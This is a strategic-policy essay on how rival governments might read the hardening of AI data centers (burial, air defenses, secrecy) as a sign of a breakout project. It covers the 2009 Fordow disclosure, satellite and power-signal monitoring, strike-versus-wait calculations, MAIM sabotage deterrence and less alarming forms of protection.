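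The error from counting related features as separate evidence grows with the number of features. Suppose that guards, blast walls, drone defenses and spare power are each twice as common at breakout sites as at protective ones. An analyst who multiplies the four ratios gets 16 and raises the probability of breakout from 5 percent to 46 percent. But an owner that fears attack will tend to buy all four at once, perhaps on the advice of one consultant. If the four always appear together, they count as a single observation with a ratio of 2, and the probability is under 10 percent.

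Multiplication can also understate the evidence. Some features are each common among innocent owners but very rarely occur together. Plenty of companies keep a building's users confidential, and a few house staff on a remote campus, but hardly any would house researchers at a site whose existence they denied. The analyst has to estimate how often each kind of owner would produce the whole pattern. American officials made this kind of judgment about an Iranian nuclear site in 2009.

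### The Fordow disclosure

On September 21, 2009, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, that it was building a second plant to enrich uranium. Four days later, President Obama and the leaders of Britain and France revealed the plant publicly. It was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, on a Revolutionary Guards base. Enrichment can produce fuel for power stations or, if taken much further, material for bombs. Obama said the plant's "size and configuration" did not fit a peaceful program.

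American officials explained the judgment to reporters the same day. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Fueling a power station takes tens of thousands, and Iran planned about 50,000 at Natanz, its declared plant. Three thousand would have needed decades to make one year's fuel for a large reactor, but could have made enough material for roughly a bomb a year.

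In an October letter to the IAEA, Iran said that foreign governments had threatened to attack its nuclear sites, including Natanz, and that it wanted a protected plant so that enrichment could continue after an attack. The fear was reasonable, since Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Iran also claimed that it had to notify the agency only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. The IAEA replied that Iran had to report a new plant as soon as it decided to build one, under a rule that Iran had accepted in 2003 and tried to renounce in 2007.

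Fordow's burial under a mountain contributed little to the American conclusion. The main halls at Natanz were underground too, and a country that feared bombing might bury either a civilian or a military plant. Fear of bombing explains Fordow's size less well, because the plant was too small to supply a power station and so could not have kept a civilian program going as a backup. It also does not explain why Iran hid the plant from inspectors, since their visits would not have made it easier to bomb through the rock. Iran had already concealed Natanz until an exile group exposed it in 2002. In 2007 American intelligence agencies had judged that if Iran ever made uranium for a bomb, it would probably do so at a covert site, and Fordow closely fitted that expectation.

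If Iran had declared the plant at the start, inspectors could have measured the output of its machines while the mountain still protected them. Even with the secrecy, American agencies concluded that Iran was giving itself the option to build a bomb, not that it had decided to build one.

The Americans' best evidence was the number of centrifuges, which physically limits what a plant is good for, so 3,000 could look wrong for a civilian purpose. An analyst looking at a data center has no comparable rule for AI chips. A hundred thousand chips could train a commercial chatbot or a model for attacking every network in a rival country, and the two might be the same model for much of the training.

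### What outsiders can observe

A rival has many sources of information about a large data center, and each leaves something open:

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Land clearing, buildings, cooling units, substations, walls, missile launchers | The chips inside and who uses them |
| Thermal images | Whether the machines are running | What they are computing |
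| Permits | Planned buildings, generators, sometimes the owner | Later changes of plan |
| Power contracts | How much electricity the site will get, and when | How the owner divides it among tasks |
| Chip deliveries | The buyer and a rough quantity | Which building the chips went to |
| Customer traffic | That the owner has real users | Which site serves them, and what the other chips do |
| Staffing | Construction crews, guards, researchers living nearby | What engineers do over a remote connection |

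Private researchers can already measure much of this with commercial photographs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its staff distinguish a data center from warehouses and factories by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and substation. They then count the fans and use the count to estimate power. At Google's data center in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. Where they had another figure for comparison, their cooling model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that figure. However, they tuned the model on some of the same data, so it may do worse on unfamiliar designs. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they at first mistook one kind of cooler for another and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for the building.

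Analysts usually then infer the number of chips from the site's power and from what the owner was buying at the time. This estimate can be wrong by a large factor, because newer chips do much more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the site at the equivalent of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2026, using 237 megawatts. It projects the equivalent of 904,000 by the third quarter of 2028, using 395 megawatts. Computing capacity would multiply by about four and a half while power rose by two-thirds, so an analyst who estimated capacity only by counting fans would miss most of the change. The same page names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this "speculative".

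This kind of tracking also works over long distances and across national borders. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia uses 170 megawatts and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. In August 2026, Epoch AI judged in its *Satellite Explorer* that one of the campus's buildings was operating, partly because there were colored smears on the cooling fans. Spinning fans can leave these smears because a satellite can record each color at a slightly different moment. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the share could be between 30 and 79 percent. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, since they have better satellites and can read intercepted messages.

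Photographs are most useful while a site is under construction. Before the roof goes on, an image may show enough of the floor to estimate the number of rows of racks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its developer's announcements. On April 21, 2025, the developer announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork still looked incomplete in August. Aerial photographs of the Colossus site in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, though the owner had permission for only 15.

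A rival can see less once a data center opens. The Federation notes that parked cars show only that staff are probably present. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using infrared images to find working data centers, which may stay at a nearly constant temperature all day, but adds that satellite images probably cannot distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Epoch AI can often make that distinction for the largest sites with the help of permits and company statements, but a rival may have no such documents for a military site or for one in a country that does not publish them.

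### Hidden data centers

A rival also has to consider sites it has not found. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate how small a data center must be before outsiders can't distinguish it from ordinary buildings. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a building that may cover only 2,000 square meters. A site with the equivalent of 1,000 could use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with the equivalent of 100 would fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

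They acknowledge that their 10-megawatt threshold rests on a single analysis, in which an image classifier recognized every data center above the threshold and missed all four below it, a very small sample. Electricity records could help, since data centers draw power steadily day and night, but cryptocurrency mines do too, and some use as much as 500 megawatts. A rival would also have to steal the records or get them with the utility's cooperation.

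All this assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the upper end difficult. They use chip production to estimate a rough upper limit. Researchers can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips are unlikely to all be in one place.

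A hidden cluster at the top of that range could have trained Grok 4 in 2025. But by the same conversion it would use about 100 megawatts, a tenth of what Amazon and Anthropic have at New Carlisle. A state that hoped to win by having the most computing power could hardly do it from a site that small, and would do better to build in plain view and conceal the purpose. A hidden cluster is more dangerous if its owner has found much more efficient methods, or has stolen a finished model and needs chips only to run and improve it.

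*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a commercial underwater data center would look very different from one meant to evade detection, and that training with 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed is feasible only under demanding conditions. Underground sites are much easier to maintain, and their builders can pass off the digging as mining or civil works, but outsiders may have a better chance of finding a finished site underground than under the sea. Intelligence agencies already use geophysical methods to look for underground construction. Suppliers' records could also help reveal a hidden site, because a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends checking these records but expects such methods to work poorly against a hidden site with strict secrecy.

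A buried site is much less suspicious if its owner announced it than if a rival discovered it. An owner that only fears missiles can apply for permits and order transformers in its own name. This gives up some protection by showing an attacker where to aim, but the rock is supposed to protect the site even when its location is known. An owner would set up a false mining company mainly to keep anyone from asking what the machines are for.

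### What the chips are computing

Researchers have begun to identify what a chip is doing from physical signals such as its power use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 to record 930 five-second traces while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Training stood out because the chip periodically stops to update the model's weights, which changes its power use in a recognizable way. They also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of them, a detector prepared for such attempts caught at least 99 percent of the disguised training.

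The result is impressive, but the method needs a probe at the chip, which a foreign government could place only with the owner's consent or a spy's help. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a meter outside the chips to look for the regular rhythm of a large training run in the power use of a whole data center, where smaller jobs run in the background. So far the method has been tested only on simulated data. It also requires access to the power supply, so both techniques are more promising for inspectors than for an adversary working from a distance.

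Even knowing that a site trains models would not tell a rival whether the owner wants protection or a breakout, because commercial AI companies train models all the time. The rival would also want to know what the model can do, whether the owner's armed forces will get it and how far ahead it is. Researchers have not shown that they can infer any of this from the power supply. A breakout might not involve an unusual training run. If the decisive advance came from AI systems doing AI research, many of the chips would be running finished models, and the site would resemble a busy commercial service.

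To learn what a model is for, a rival needs documents, messages or people, so it would have to recruit an employee or break into the company's network. The strictest security standards are meant to stop both. Barnett and Scher think that the visibility a regime like MAIM needs is probably high now, because frontier training takes so many chips, but that this could change. Their confidence seems justified about the existence of large sites, but much less so about their purpose. Security meant to keep out thieves also unintentionally hides evidence that might have shown the project to be harmless, leaving the rival to rely on photographs of the buildings' exteriors.

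### Errors of judgment

Analysts who lack direct evidence often assume the worst. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council suggests that a military complex under construction in southwest Beijing might conceal a data center for developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people at nearly all mental tasks. The complex covers about 1,500 acres, shows signs of underground work, has room to expand and lies near a lake that could cool the machines and partly mask their heat. Webster says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a government running a covert program would try to hide any evidence.

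The last point is true, but it cannot make the hypothesis more likely. If a hidden project would leave no traces, finding none is equally probable with or without the project, and the analyst's estimate should not change. In practice a large data center would probably leave some traces, such as power lines or warm water in the lake, so their absence should lower the estimate. American analysts made a related mistake about Iraq before the 2003 invasion. A presidential commission found that they had explained away evidence against an Iraqi weapons program, partly by assuming that Iraq was good at deception.

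Worst-case analysis can justify preparing for a danger that a government considers only 14 percent likely, if the danger is grave enough. But the government would be wrong to treat that danger as certain, or to forget that acting on a false alarm may also be disastrous.

Mirror-imaging is the habit of assuming that foreigners think as we do. India's nuclear tests in May 1998 surprised American intelligence. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the review of the failure, concluded that officials had expected India's new government to behave as an American one would, even though the ruling party had campaigned on a promise to acquire the bomb.

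The habit can mislead analysts of data centers in either direction. An American used to private developers might mistake a Chinese military site for a commercial one. A Chinese analyst used to officials choosing where computing goes might see a national plan in a dozen unrelated campuses in Texas. People who believe that their own country must race for AI are also likely to believe that its rival is racing. *Against racing to AGI* lists this belief among four assumptions behind the case for racing and rejects the idea that an opponent is certain to race. An analyst who takes the race for granted in effect starts from a high estimate, which in the invented example was enough to raise the result from 23 percent to 88 percent.

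Finally, a rival may correctly conclude that a breakout project exists but look for it in the wrong building. The biggest, most remote and best-protected site attracts the most attention, but these features reflect how much the owner spent and what it fears. The leading project may rent its chips from another company, as Anthropic does at Colossus 1, or share a campus with thousands of ordinary customers. A project trying to avoid notice would have good reason to do either. Its rival could spend months watching a fortified desert campus that only runs AI services for customers.

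## How protection changes a rival's incentive to strike

A government that cannot tell whether a data center's owner is merely cautious or is pursuing a breakout project still has to decide what to do during construction. Its decision depends partly on which options it will lose once construction is finished. Cold War strategists faced a version of this problem, and they judged a fortification by what it protected.

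### Silos, missile defenses and shelters

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. A missile on an open launch pad is easy to destroy, so in a crisis its owner would be tempted to fire before losing it, and the other side would be tempted to attack before the owner fired. A silo reduces both temptations. The attacker needs at least one accurate warhead for each buried missile and cannot count on destroying them all, so the owner can wait until it is sure it has been attacked. The other side loses only the ability to disarm the owner, which it does not need unless it plans to attack.

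Defending cities has the opposite effect. A state that could shoot down most of the missiles aimed at its population would have less to fear from starting a war, especially if its first strike left fewer missiles to stop. Its rival would then build more missiles, or consider striking before the defenses were ready. McNamara made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in New Jersey in 1967. By McNamara's account, Kosygin replied angrily that defense was moral and offense was immoral.

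The Soviet government later changed its mind. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, both countries agreed not to defend their whole territory. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, each with up to 100 interceptors. In 1974 they reduced this to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its defenses around Moscow. The United States chose a silo field in North Dakota and shut the site down after a few months of full operation. It withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

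The treaty did not cover civil defense, which became a separate dispute. In the mid-1970s, American critics of détente argued that Soviet shelters and evacuation plans showed that the government was preparing to fight and survive a nuclear war. T. K. Jones, who had led a study of the subject at Boeing, claimed that Soviet industry could recover within a few years. The CIA published a more cautious assessment in 1978, estimating that the program employed more than 100,000 people full time and that blast shelters could hold 10 to 20 percent of the urban population. It estimated that the Soviet Union would still suffer well over 100 million casualties if it had only a few hours' warning, and that a week or more to evacuate the cities might reduce that to the low tens of millions. The CIA did not believe that the program would embolden Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack.

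Both sides accepted that the shelters existed but disagreed about what they were for. Switzerland was also building shelters, eventually enough for nearly everyone in the country, but nobody took this as preparation for a war of aggression, because Switzerland had no nuclear weapons. Similarly, Emirati plans for data centers inside mountains did not make anyone suspect a breakout. Identical tunnels would cause more concern in a country with a leading AI project.

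### Which case a data center resembles

A breakout project resembles a missile defense under construction. It gives its owner a decisive advantage only when it is finished, and a rival can roughly predict when its own position will become much worse. Hardening protects the project until then, so a rival that expects a breakout has reason to act before the protection is complete. A rival loses little, however, if a data center that serves ordinary customers becomes harder to destroy.

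*AI Sovereignty* (2026) considers it plausible that rivals will target clusters of data centers that train and run military AI, and compares this with the Cold War practice of keeping lists of airfields, missile silos and the facilities that served them. If a government relied on such a center to interpret radar and satellite data, and the center suddenly stopped working, the government might assume that a larger attack was coming and feel pressure to respond while it still could. A center that could survive an initial attack would give the government time to find out what had happened, which would be safer for both countries.

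The same data center can support both military operations and AI development. If a gigawatt campus uses some of its chips to interpret radar data and the rest to train a frontier model, hardening the campus protects both activities. A rival that bombed the campus to stop the training would also deprive the owner's armed forces of the radar analysis, and the owner could not be sure which activity the rival had meant to stop. Nuclear strategists call this problem entanglement, and they already worry about it with satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

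A rival can partly judge from a buried data center's size whether it protects military systems or frontier training. The military systems a government most needs to keep running in a crisis probably require much less power than frontier training, so it could bury them in a facility of a few megawatts and leave the rest above ground. A fully buried gigawatt data center would be harder to explain as protection for early-warning systems. This argument would weaken if armies came to depend on millions of AI agents working at once, because the chips for running them might fill a whole campus.

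### The zone of immunity

Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, gave the best-known version of the argument for striking before protection is complete. In early 2012, when Iran had just begun enriching uranium at Fordow, he warned that the Iranian program was about to enter a "zone of immunity." The plant was some 80 to 90 meters under a mountain, too deep for Israel's bombs. In his view, Israel's deadline for striking was the point when too much of the program was underground for an Israeli attack to stop it. Iran might reach that point well before it built a bomb, or even decided to build one.

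American officials saw less urgency, partly because the United States had the GBU-57, a bomb of about 30,000 pounds designed for deeply buried targets, and B-2 bombers that could deliver it. A site can therefore be immune to one attacker and vulnerable to another. The weakest rival is the first to lose the ability to destroy the site, so it must either strike before then or trust a stronger ally to act later. Israel could look to the United States, but a government that feared an American breakout in AI would have more trouble finding such an ally.

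Israel did not attack in 2012, although Iran went on to install some 2,700 centrifuges at Fordow. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran stopped enriching uranium there and removed well over half of the machines. It resumed enrichment in 2019, after the United States left the agreement. The supposed deadline passed without leading directly to a strike or a bomb, and diplomacy stopped enrichment at Fordow for several years, which Israeli bombs could not have done.

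In June 2025, Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran, and on June 22 American B-2s dropped 12 GBU-57s on Fordow. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the crews had aimed at two ventilation shafts. Iran had tried to cap the shafts with concrete a few days earlier, but the first bombs broke the caps open and later ones went down the shafts. Specialists at an American defense agency had studied the site for about 15 years.

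Accounts of the damage differed. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment sites, while a leaked early assessment by American military intelligence estimated that they had set the nuclear program back a few months. The Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said that the centrifuges at Fordow were no longer working but that Iran could start enriching again within months. Iran also had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further, and IAEA inspectors no longer knew where all of it was. In November 2025 they still had not been allowed back into Fordow.

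The shafts are relevant to an owner thinking of burying a data center, because a buried data center would also need large openings to the surface. The missing uranium is just as relevant, because a copy of a model's weights is even easier to move to safety than a few hundred kilograms of metal.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear program. But Iran had no nuclear weapons. It responded to the American strikes by firing missiles at a base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed within two days. The strikes show that a determined great power can reach a deeply buried site, but they offer little evidence about whether it would dare to attack one in a country that could destroy the attacker's cities.

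### When striking now beats waiting

A simple calculation shows how these pressures combine. Let *b* be the chance that a project is a breakout, *L* the rival's loss from a breakout, and *K* its loss from striking. Let *s0* be the chance that a strike succeeds today, and *s1* the lower chance once the owner has hardened the site. The calculation assumes that waiting will reveal the project's purpose in time for a later strike, and that this strike would still be worthwhile if the project proved to be a breakout.

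If the rival strikes now, it pays *K* whatever the project turns out to be. It also suffers the loss if the project was a breakout and the strike fails. Its expected cost is:

K + b × (1 − s0) × L

If it waits, it pays nothing when the project turns out to be harmless. If the project is a breakout, the rival strikes later with a lower chance of success. The expected cost of waiting is:

b × [K + (1 − s1) × L]

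Striking now is better when the first amount is smaller than the second, which simplifies to:

b × L × (s0 − s1) > K × (1 − b)

The left side is what the rival loses by giving up its better chance of success, and the right side is what it saves by not attacking a harmless project.

Suppose that a breakout would cost the rival 100 units, and that hardening cuts the chance of a successful strike from 90 to 30 percent. All of these numbers are invented:

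| Chance of breakout | Cost of striking | Expected cost if it strikes now | Expected cost if it waits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 22 | 18 | Wait |
| 30% | 20 | 23 | 27 | Strike now |
| 20% | 10 | 12 | 16 | Strike now |

When the penalty for striking is 20, the rival should attack once it thinks a breakout is more than 25 percent likely. When the penalty is 10, the threshold falls to about 14 percent. Moving a data center to the desert could reduce the penalty in this way.

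The rival has reason to hurry when it expects its chance of success to fall. If a site has always been hard to hit, or will stay vulnerable, *s0* and *s1* are equal, the left side is zero, and the rival gains nothing by hurrying. The most dangerous period is from when the rival learns that protection is coming until the work is finished. For a gigawatt site under rock, that period would probably last more than three years, and the rival could watch the digging throughout.

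Hardening can also raise the rival's estimate of *b*. In the invented example about burial, an analyst who saw an underground site raised the estimate from 5 percent to 61 percent, far above the 25 percent threshold. If attacks elsewhere had already led many innocent owners to build caverns, the same analyst would reach only 14 percent and would wait. In that case, burial would make a later strike just as difficult but would be much less likely to provoke an early one.

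The calculation favors waiting because it assumes that the rival will learn the truth in time. If the rival would learn nothing by waiting, it has no reason to delay an attack it intends to make. With the same numbers and a loss of 20 from striking, it should attack whenever it thinks the chance of a breakout is above 22 percent, even if the owner never protects the site. If it would learn the truth and could still strike just as easily, it should wait unless it is already certain of a breakout. Better information can therefore do more to hold a rival back than leaving a site unprotected.

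### Retaliation and error

The rule's biggest simplification is that it treats *K* as a single fixed number, when most of the harm a rival risks by striking a nuclear power comes from how that power might respond. Suppose that the attack itself adds 10 to *K* and a 10 percent chance of a war as bad as a breakout adds another 10, giving the 20 used above. If the chance of war is 30 percent, *K* rises to 40, and a later strike that would probably fail is no longer worth making. The rival then has to choose between striking now and never striking, and it should strike only if it thinks a breakout is more than 44 percent likely. If war is certain, it should never strike.

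*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result for a nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from nuclear war, and *I* the loss the attacker suffers whether or not the strike succeeds. A first strike is then worthwhile only if the gain from success is at least (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) ÷ π. With π at 0.9 and *I* at 10, raising *D* from 100 to 1,000 raises this minimum gain from about 22 to about 122. The same paper argues that an AGI race lacks this restraint, because the winner would dominate the loser so completely that the loser could not launch a second strike.

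That may be true after a breakout, but a rival that bombs a data center beforehand faces an owner whose nuclear forces are intact. In the formula, a successful first strike removes the enemy's ability to retaliate, whereas a successful strike on a data center destroys only the computers. The attacker therefore has to fear nuclear retaliation even if every bomb hits its target. For nuclear powers, this should make striking a data center much less attractive than it appears with the invented numbers.

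Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similar judgment about the United States and China. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Policymakers are also likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as nobody has seen it. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall et al. think a state might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this most likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. The estimate of *b* would then be close to certain, and fear of retaliation would be the main restraint on a government.

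An owner can also try to raise *K* by threatening to respond to an attack, without building anything. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that the United States commit itself to specific responses to attacks on AI infrastructure, such as economic sanctions, with a detailed classified policy behind a vaguer public one. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher version, massive retaliation, as part of a risky alternative to accepting MAIM. A commenter who defended MAIM below their article called such a threat "effective hardening" and thought it plausible but destabilizing. Unlike a cavern, a threat can be announced in an afternoon, so a rival would have no three-year construction period in which to attack, although it might not believe the threat.

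*L* also depends on what the rival thinks the winner would do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a leading state could avert a preventive war merely by making its adversaries more confident that it would not trample them. If this halved *L* to 50 while the cost of a strike stayed at 20, the rival should attack only if it thought a breakout more than 44 percent likely. Doubling the cost of a strike would have the same effect on its decision.

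The threshold again rises to 44 percent if the rival is only half sure that the project is in the building it can hit, because its chance of success today drops from 90 to 45 percent. A government that accounted for this doubt would be more cautious, but governments are often overconfident in their intelligence, and one that believed it had found the right building would act on the lower threshold. The rule also leaves out the harm to an innocent owner whose building is hit by mistake, which a fearful attacker might ignore until the owner responded.

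Finally, the rule allows the rival only one kind of attack, while MAIM relies mainly on quieter ones. If a hidden cyberattack cost only 2 and had the same chances of success, the rival should launch it once its suspicion reached just over 3 percent. Better protection against hackers would prevent many such attacks on harmless projects, but would leave a very frightened rival with only the higher-cost options. *Against racing to AGI* warns of this and adds that it could happen even if only some states lost the ability to sabotage a project, or if they could still do some damage but not enough. Even in wartime, states with strong hacking forces have rarely caused severe damage to a chosen target through cyberattacks alone.

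### How long a strike would delay a project

All of this assumes that a successful strike prevents a breakout. A quantitative model published in 2026 tests that assumption by estimating how long the United States or China would need to recover from attacks on its computing capacity. It starts with the amount of computing needed to reach a milestone such as superintelligence, and uses forecasts of chip supply and algorithmic improvements to predict when each country would get there. It then simulates the loss of part of a country's capacity and calculates the delay, assuming that the country keeps spending and building as fast as before.

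The modeled attacks range from a single round of strikes to a continuing campaign:

| Attack | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Destroy 50 to 90 percent of existing capacity | Little delay, because new chips soon replace those lost |
| Destroy the main chip factories | A peak delay nearly ten times longer, but only if the attack comes early |
| Do both | A similar peak delay, but useful until later in the project |
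| Do both and keep destroying 90 percent of new capacity every month | A much longer delay |

An attack in the last year before superintelligence did not delay it by more than three years in any of these scenarios. The overall estimate is a delay of roughly one to five years, depending on the attack's timing and scale. There are at most ten of the most advanced chip factories, but an attack on both factories and data centers would involve several dozen targets, and a large site might contain several buildings and power connections that the attacker had to hit separately. This would be especially hard for China, which would need to destroy more sites than the United States would, with forces less able to reach across an ocean.

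Destroying data centers alone achieves little, as a simpler calculation shows. Suppose that a country doubles its computing capacity every ten months, the recent pace for the largest single sites. In the ten months after an attack, it would install as many chips as it had owned before the attack, so even if it had lost everything, it would regain its original capacity. If it had lost 90 percent, it would reach double its original capacity about five months later than it would have without the attack, and eight times that capacity only about a month and a half later. This assumes that the factories, power plants and construction crews all keep working.

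The victim could also make better use of its surviving chips by concentrating them. In the model, the government gives 90 percent of the remaining chips, and of later deliveries, to the leading AI company, which uses them only for research. An attack could therefore create the concentrated national project that the attacker had feared. Concentrating the chips almost cancels the effect of destroying both data centers and factories. After some attacks on factories alone, the leading company has more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

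These results depend heavily on the assumption that the victim can and will replace its losses. Amazon had not fully restored its cloud region in the Emirates six months after two direct hits, and large transformers and other parts can take years to arrive. Investors might refuse to pay for new sites while strikes continued. The model also counts only chips, although an attacker could target power plants or researchers, and it forecasts a race to superintelligence that may not unfold as expected. The model is better evidence that one round of strikes would not end a project than of how many months the project would lose.

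A delay of a year could still matter a great deal. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in AI. If that gap persisted, a six-month setback would remove the American lead without ending the American program. But the rival might have started a war to gain only six months, and the owner would now have a strong reason to race.

The same uncertainty changes the value of burial. If a strike can only delay a project, the rule should use lower chances of success both today and after hardening. With values of 40 and 30 percent instead of 90 and 30, a rival facing a cost of 20 should strike early only if it thinks a breakout is more than 67 percent likely. The rival loses little by letting the owner finish the walls. If the owner can replace the chips within a year, it also gains little from the walls and might do better to spend the money on spare transformers,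 prepared sites and guaranteed chip deliveries. A cavern is worth more when a project is close to finishing or its chips would be very hard to replace.

### Whether the threat of sabotage can deter

Critics of MAIM doubt that data centers are vulnerable enough, and for long enough, to support it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that owners can rebuild destroyed data centers, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. A determined enough military might also take its project underground. They add that a state planning a MAIM attack could be deterred, since the American government suggested in 2018 that it might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

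MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, examines the forms of sabotage in more detail. Developers monitor a training run closely, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved copy. Malware designed to destroy hardware would have to work on many kinds of equipment run by different companies, and operators could cut the power when they noticed it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges at Natanz, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis had seen, American and Chinese teams routinely sabotaged each other's projects, but neither side stopped the other. These exercises are weak evidence of what real attacks could do, though they fit the results of the strike model.

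MIRI's essay argues that the prospect of a delay will not make a state give up its project if it believes that superintelligence would bring permanent security or world dominance. Its rivals would have to threaten something it values more than the project, such as its wider economy or armed forces. MAIM would then change from a threat to make the project fail into a threat to punish the country, which is more likely to lead to a general war. An owner that hardened its data center could unintentionally push its rivals toward such threats.

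Abecassis would set the limits earlier, for example on advanced chip factories or on the amount of computing power gathered in one place. Outsiders can see these more easily than automated research inside a company, and in the strike model, attacks on factories also work best when they come early. But governments have the least evidence of danger at that stage, and they would be threatening war over a technology that most of them still regarded as commercial.

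Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a project. The owner would learn from small acts of sabotage that its rivals were alarmed and might do more. It would have to divert money and time from research to protection, and it might choose a less threatening way to develop AI. They also expect the automated research that would lead to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave rivals time to intervene. They still doubt that building underground would put a project beyond rivals' reach.

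Sabotage can be useful without being decisive, because the prospect of delay might change what companies and governments do with reckless projects. But MAIM is less of a guarantee if rivals can only slow a determined owner, who may accept the delay, particularly if it thinks losing the race would be worse. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney later gave a rough estimate of 70 percent for the chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He thinks it 60 percent likely that China would then delay the American program by at least six months, and 60 percent likely that Washington would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work as described. The figures are one researcher's judgments, but they show that MAIM can be unlikely to work even when each step is fairly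 likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja treat hardening as a sign of hostility in at least one situation. If a state has rejected calls for transparency, ignored milder acts of sabotage and still hardens its project, they write, others will have "ample confirmation of the rival’s belligerent intentions". The earlier refusals support that conclusion, but the hardening adds much less evidence, because a peaceful state would also want better protection after rivals attacked its computers. Amazon's customers and the Emirati government responded to attacks in much the same way. A MAIM regime that began with sabotage would therefore lead more harmless projects to harden, making hardening less useful to rivals for identifying dangerous ones.

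## Ways to protect data centers without alarming rivals

An owner that fears attack but has no plan for breakout wants protection that does not frighten a rival into striking. It could limit what it builds, promise not to build certain things, let outsiders inspect its sites, or explain itself when something goes wrong. The value of each option depends on what a rival could check, how much safety the owner would give up, and how a state planning breakout could cheat.

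### Stopping thieves and drones but not missiles

Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against hardening AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. An owner could still harden a data center selectively, protecting it against thieves, disloyal employees, terrorists and cheap drones without burying it or defending it against a major power's missiles. The owner might vet staff, guard the model weights, keep trucks away from the walls and put screens over the chillers.

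A commercial data center owner in the United States or China would lose little by forgoing missile defenses and underground construction. It cannot buy a Patriot battery, and building in a cavern would delay opening by a year or more. The data center would remain exposed mainly to attack by another nuclear power, which the owner's government already deters by other means.

Selective hardening is poor evidence of good intentions, because a rushed breakout project would also leave its data halls on the surface. It helps mainly by removing the pressure to attack soon. If the halls will be as easy to hit next year as they are now, a worried government can wait and learn more.

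It is hard to separate air defenses that would alarm a rival from those that would not. Guns and short-range missiles that shoot down drones can also stop some cruise missiles, and a Patriot battery that guards a city may also cover a data center on its outskirts. Patriots are mobile, so a government could leave a site undefended for years and bring them in for the last months of a project. The United States and Russia faced a similar problem in the 1990s when they tried to allow defenses against shorter-range missiles but not a shield against intercontinental ones. They negotiated for about four years over the permitted speeds of interceptors and test targets, and the resulting agreement never took effect.

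A rougher distinction might be enough for data centers. States could accept short-range defenses and object only to systems that can intercept ballistic missiles. Those systems have large radars and launchers that are visible in satellite images. Short-range defenses would stop a few cruise missiles, but a major power could fire more than they could stop.

Dispersal is harder to classify. Cloud companies keep copies of data in several regions in case of fire or power failure, which can't reasonably be called fortification. But if engineers learn to run one training job across many distant sites, the same network could keep a breakout project going after a strike on any one of them. Very fast links between the sites would be a clue to this use, though ordinary cloud services also benefit from fast links. Any limit should probably leave out dispersal, since most of the industry does it for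 good reasons.

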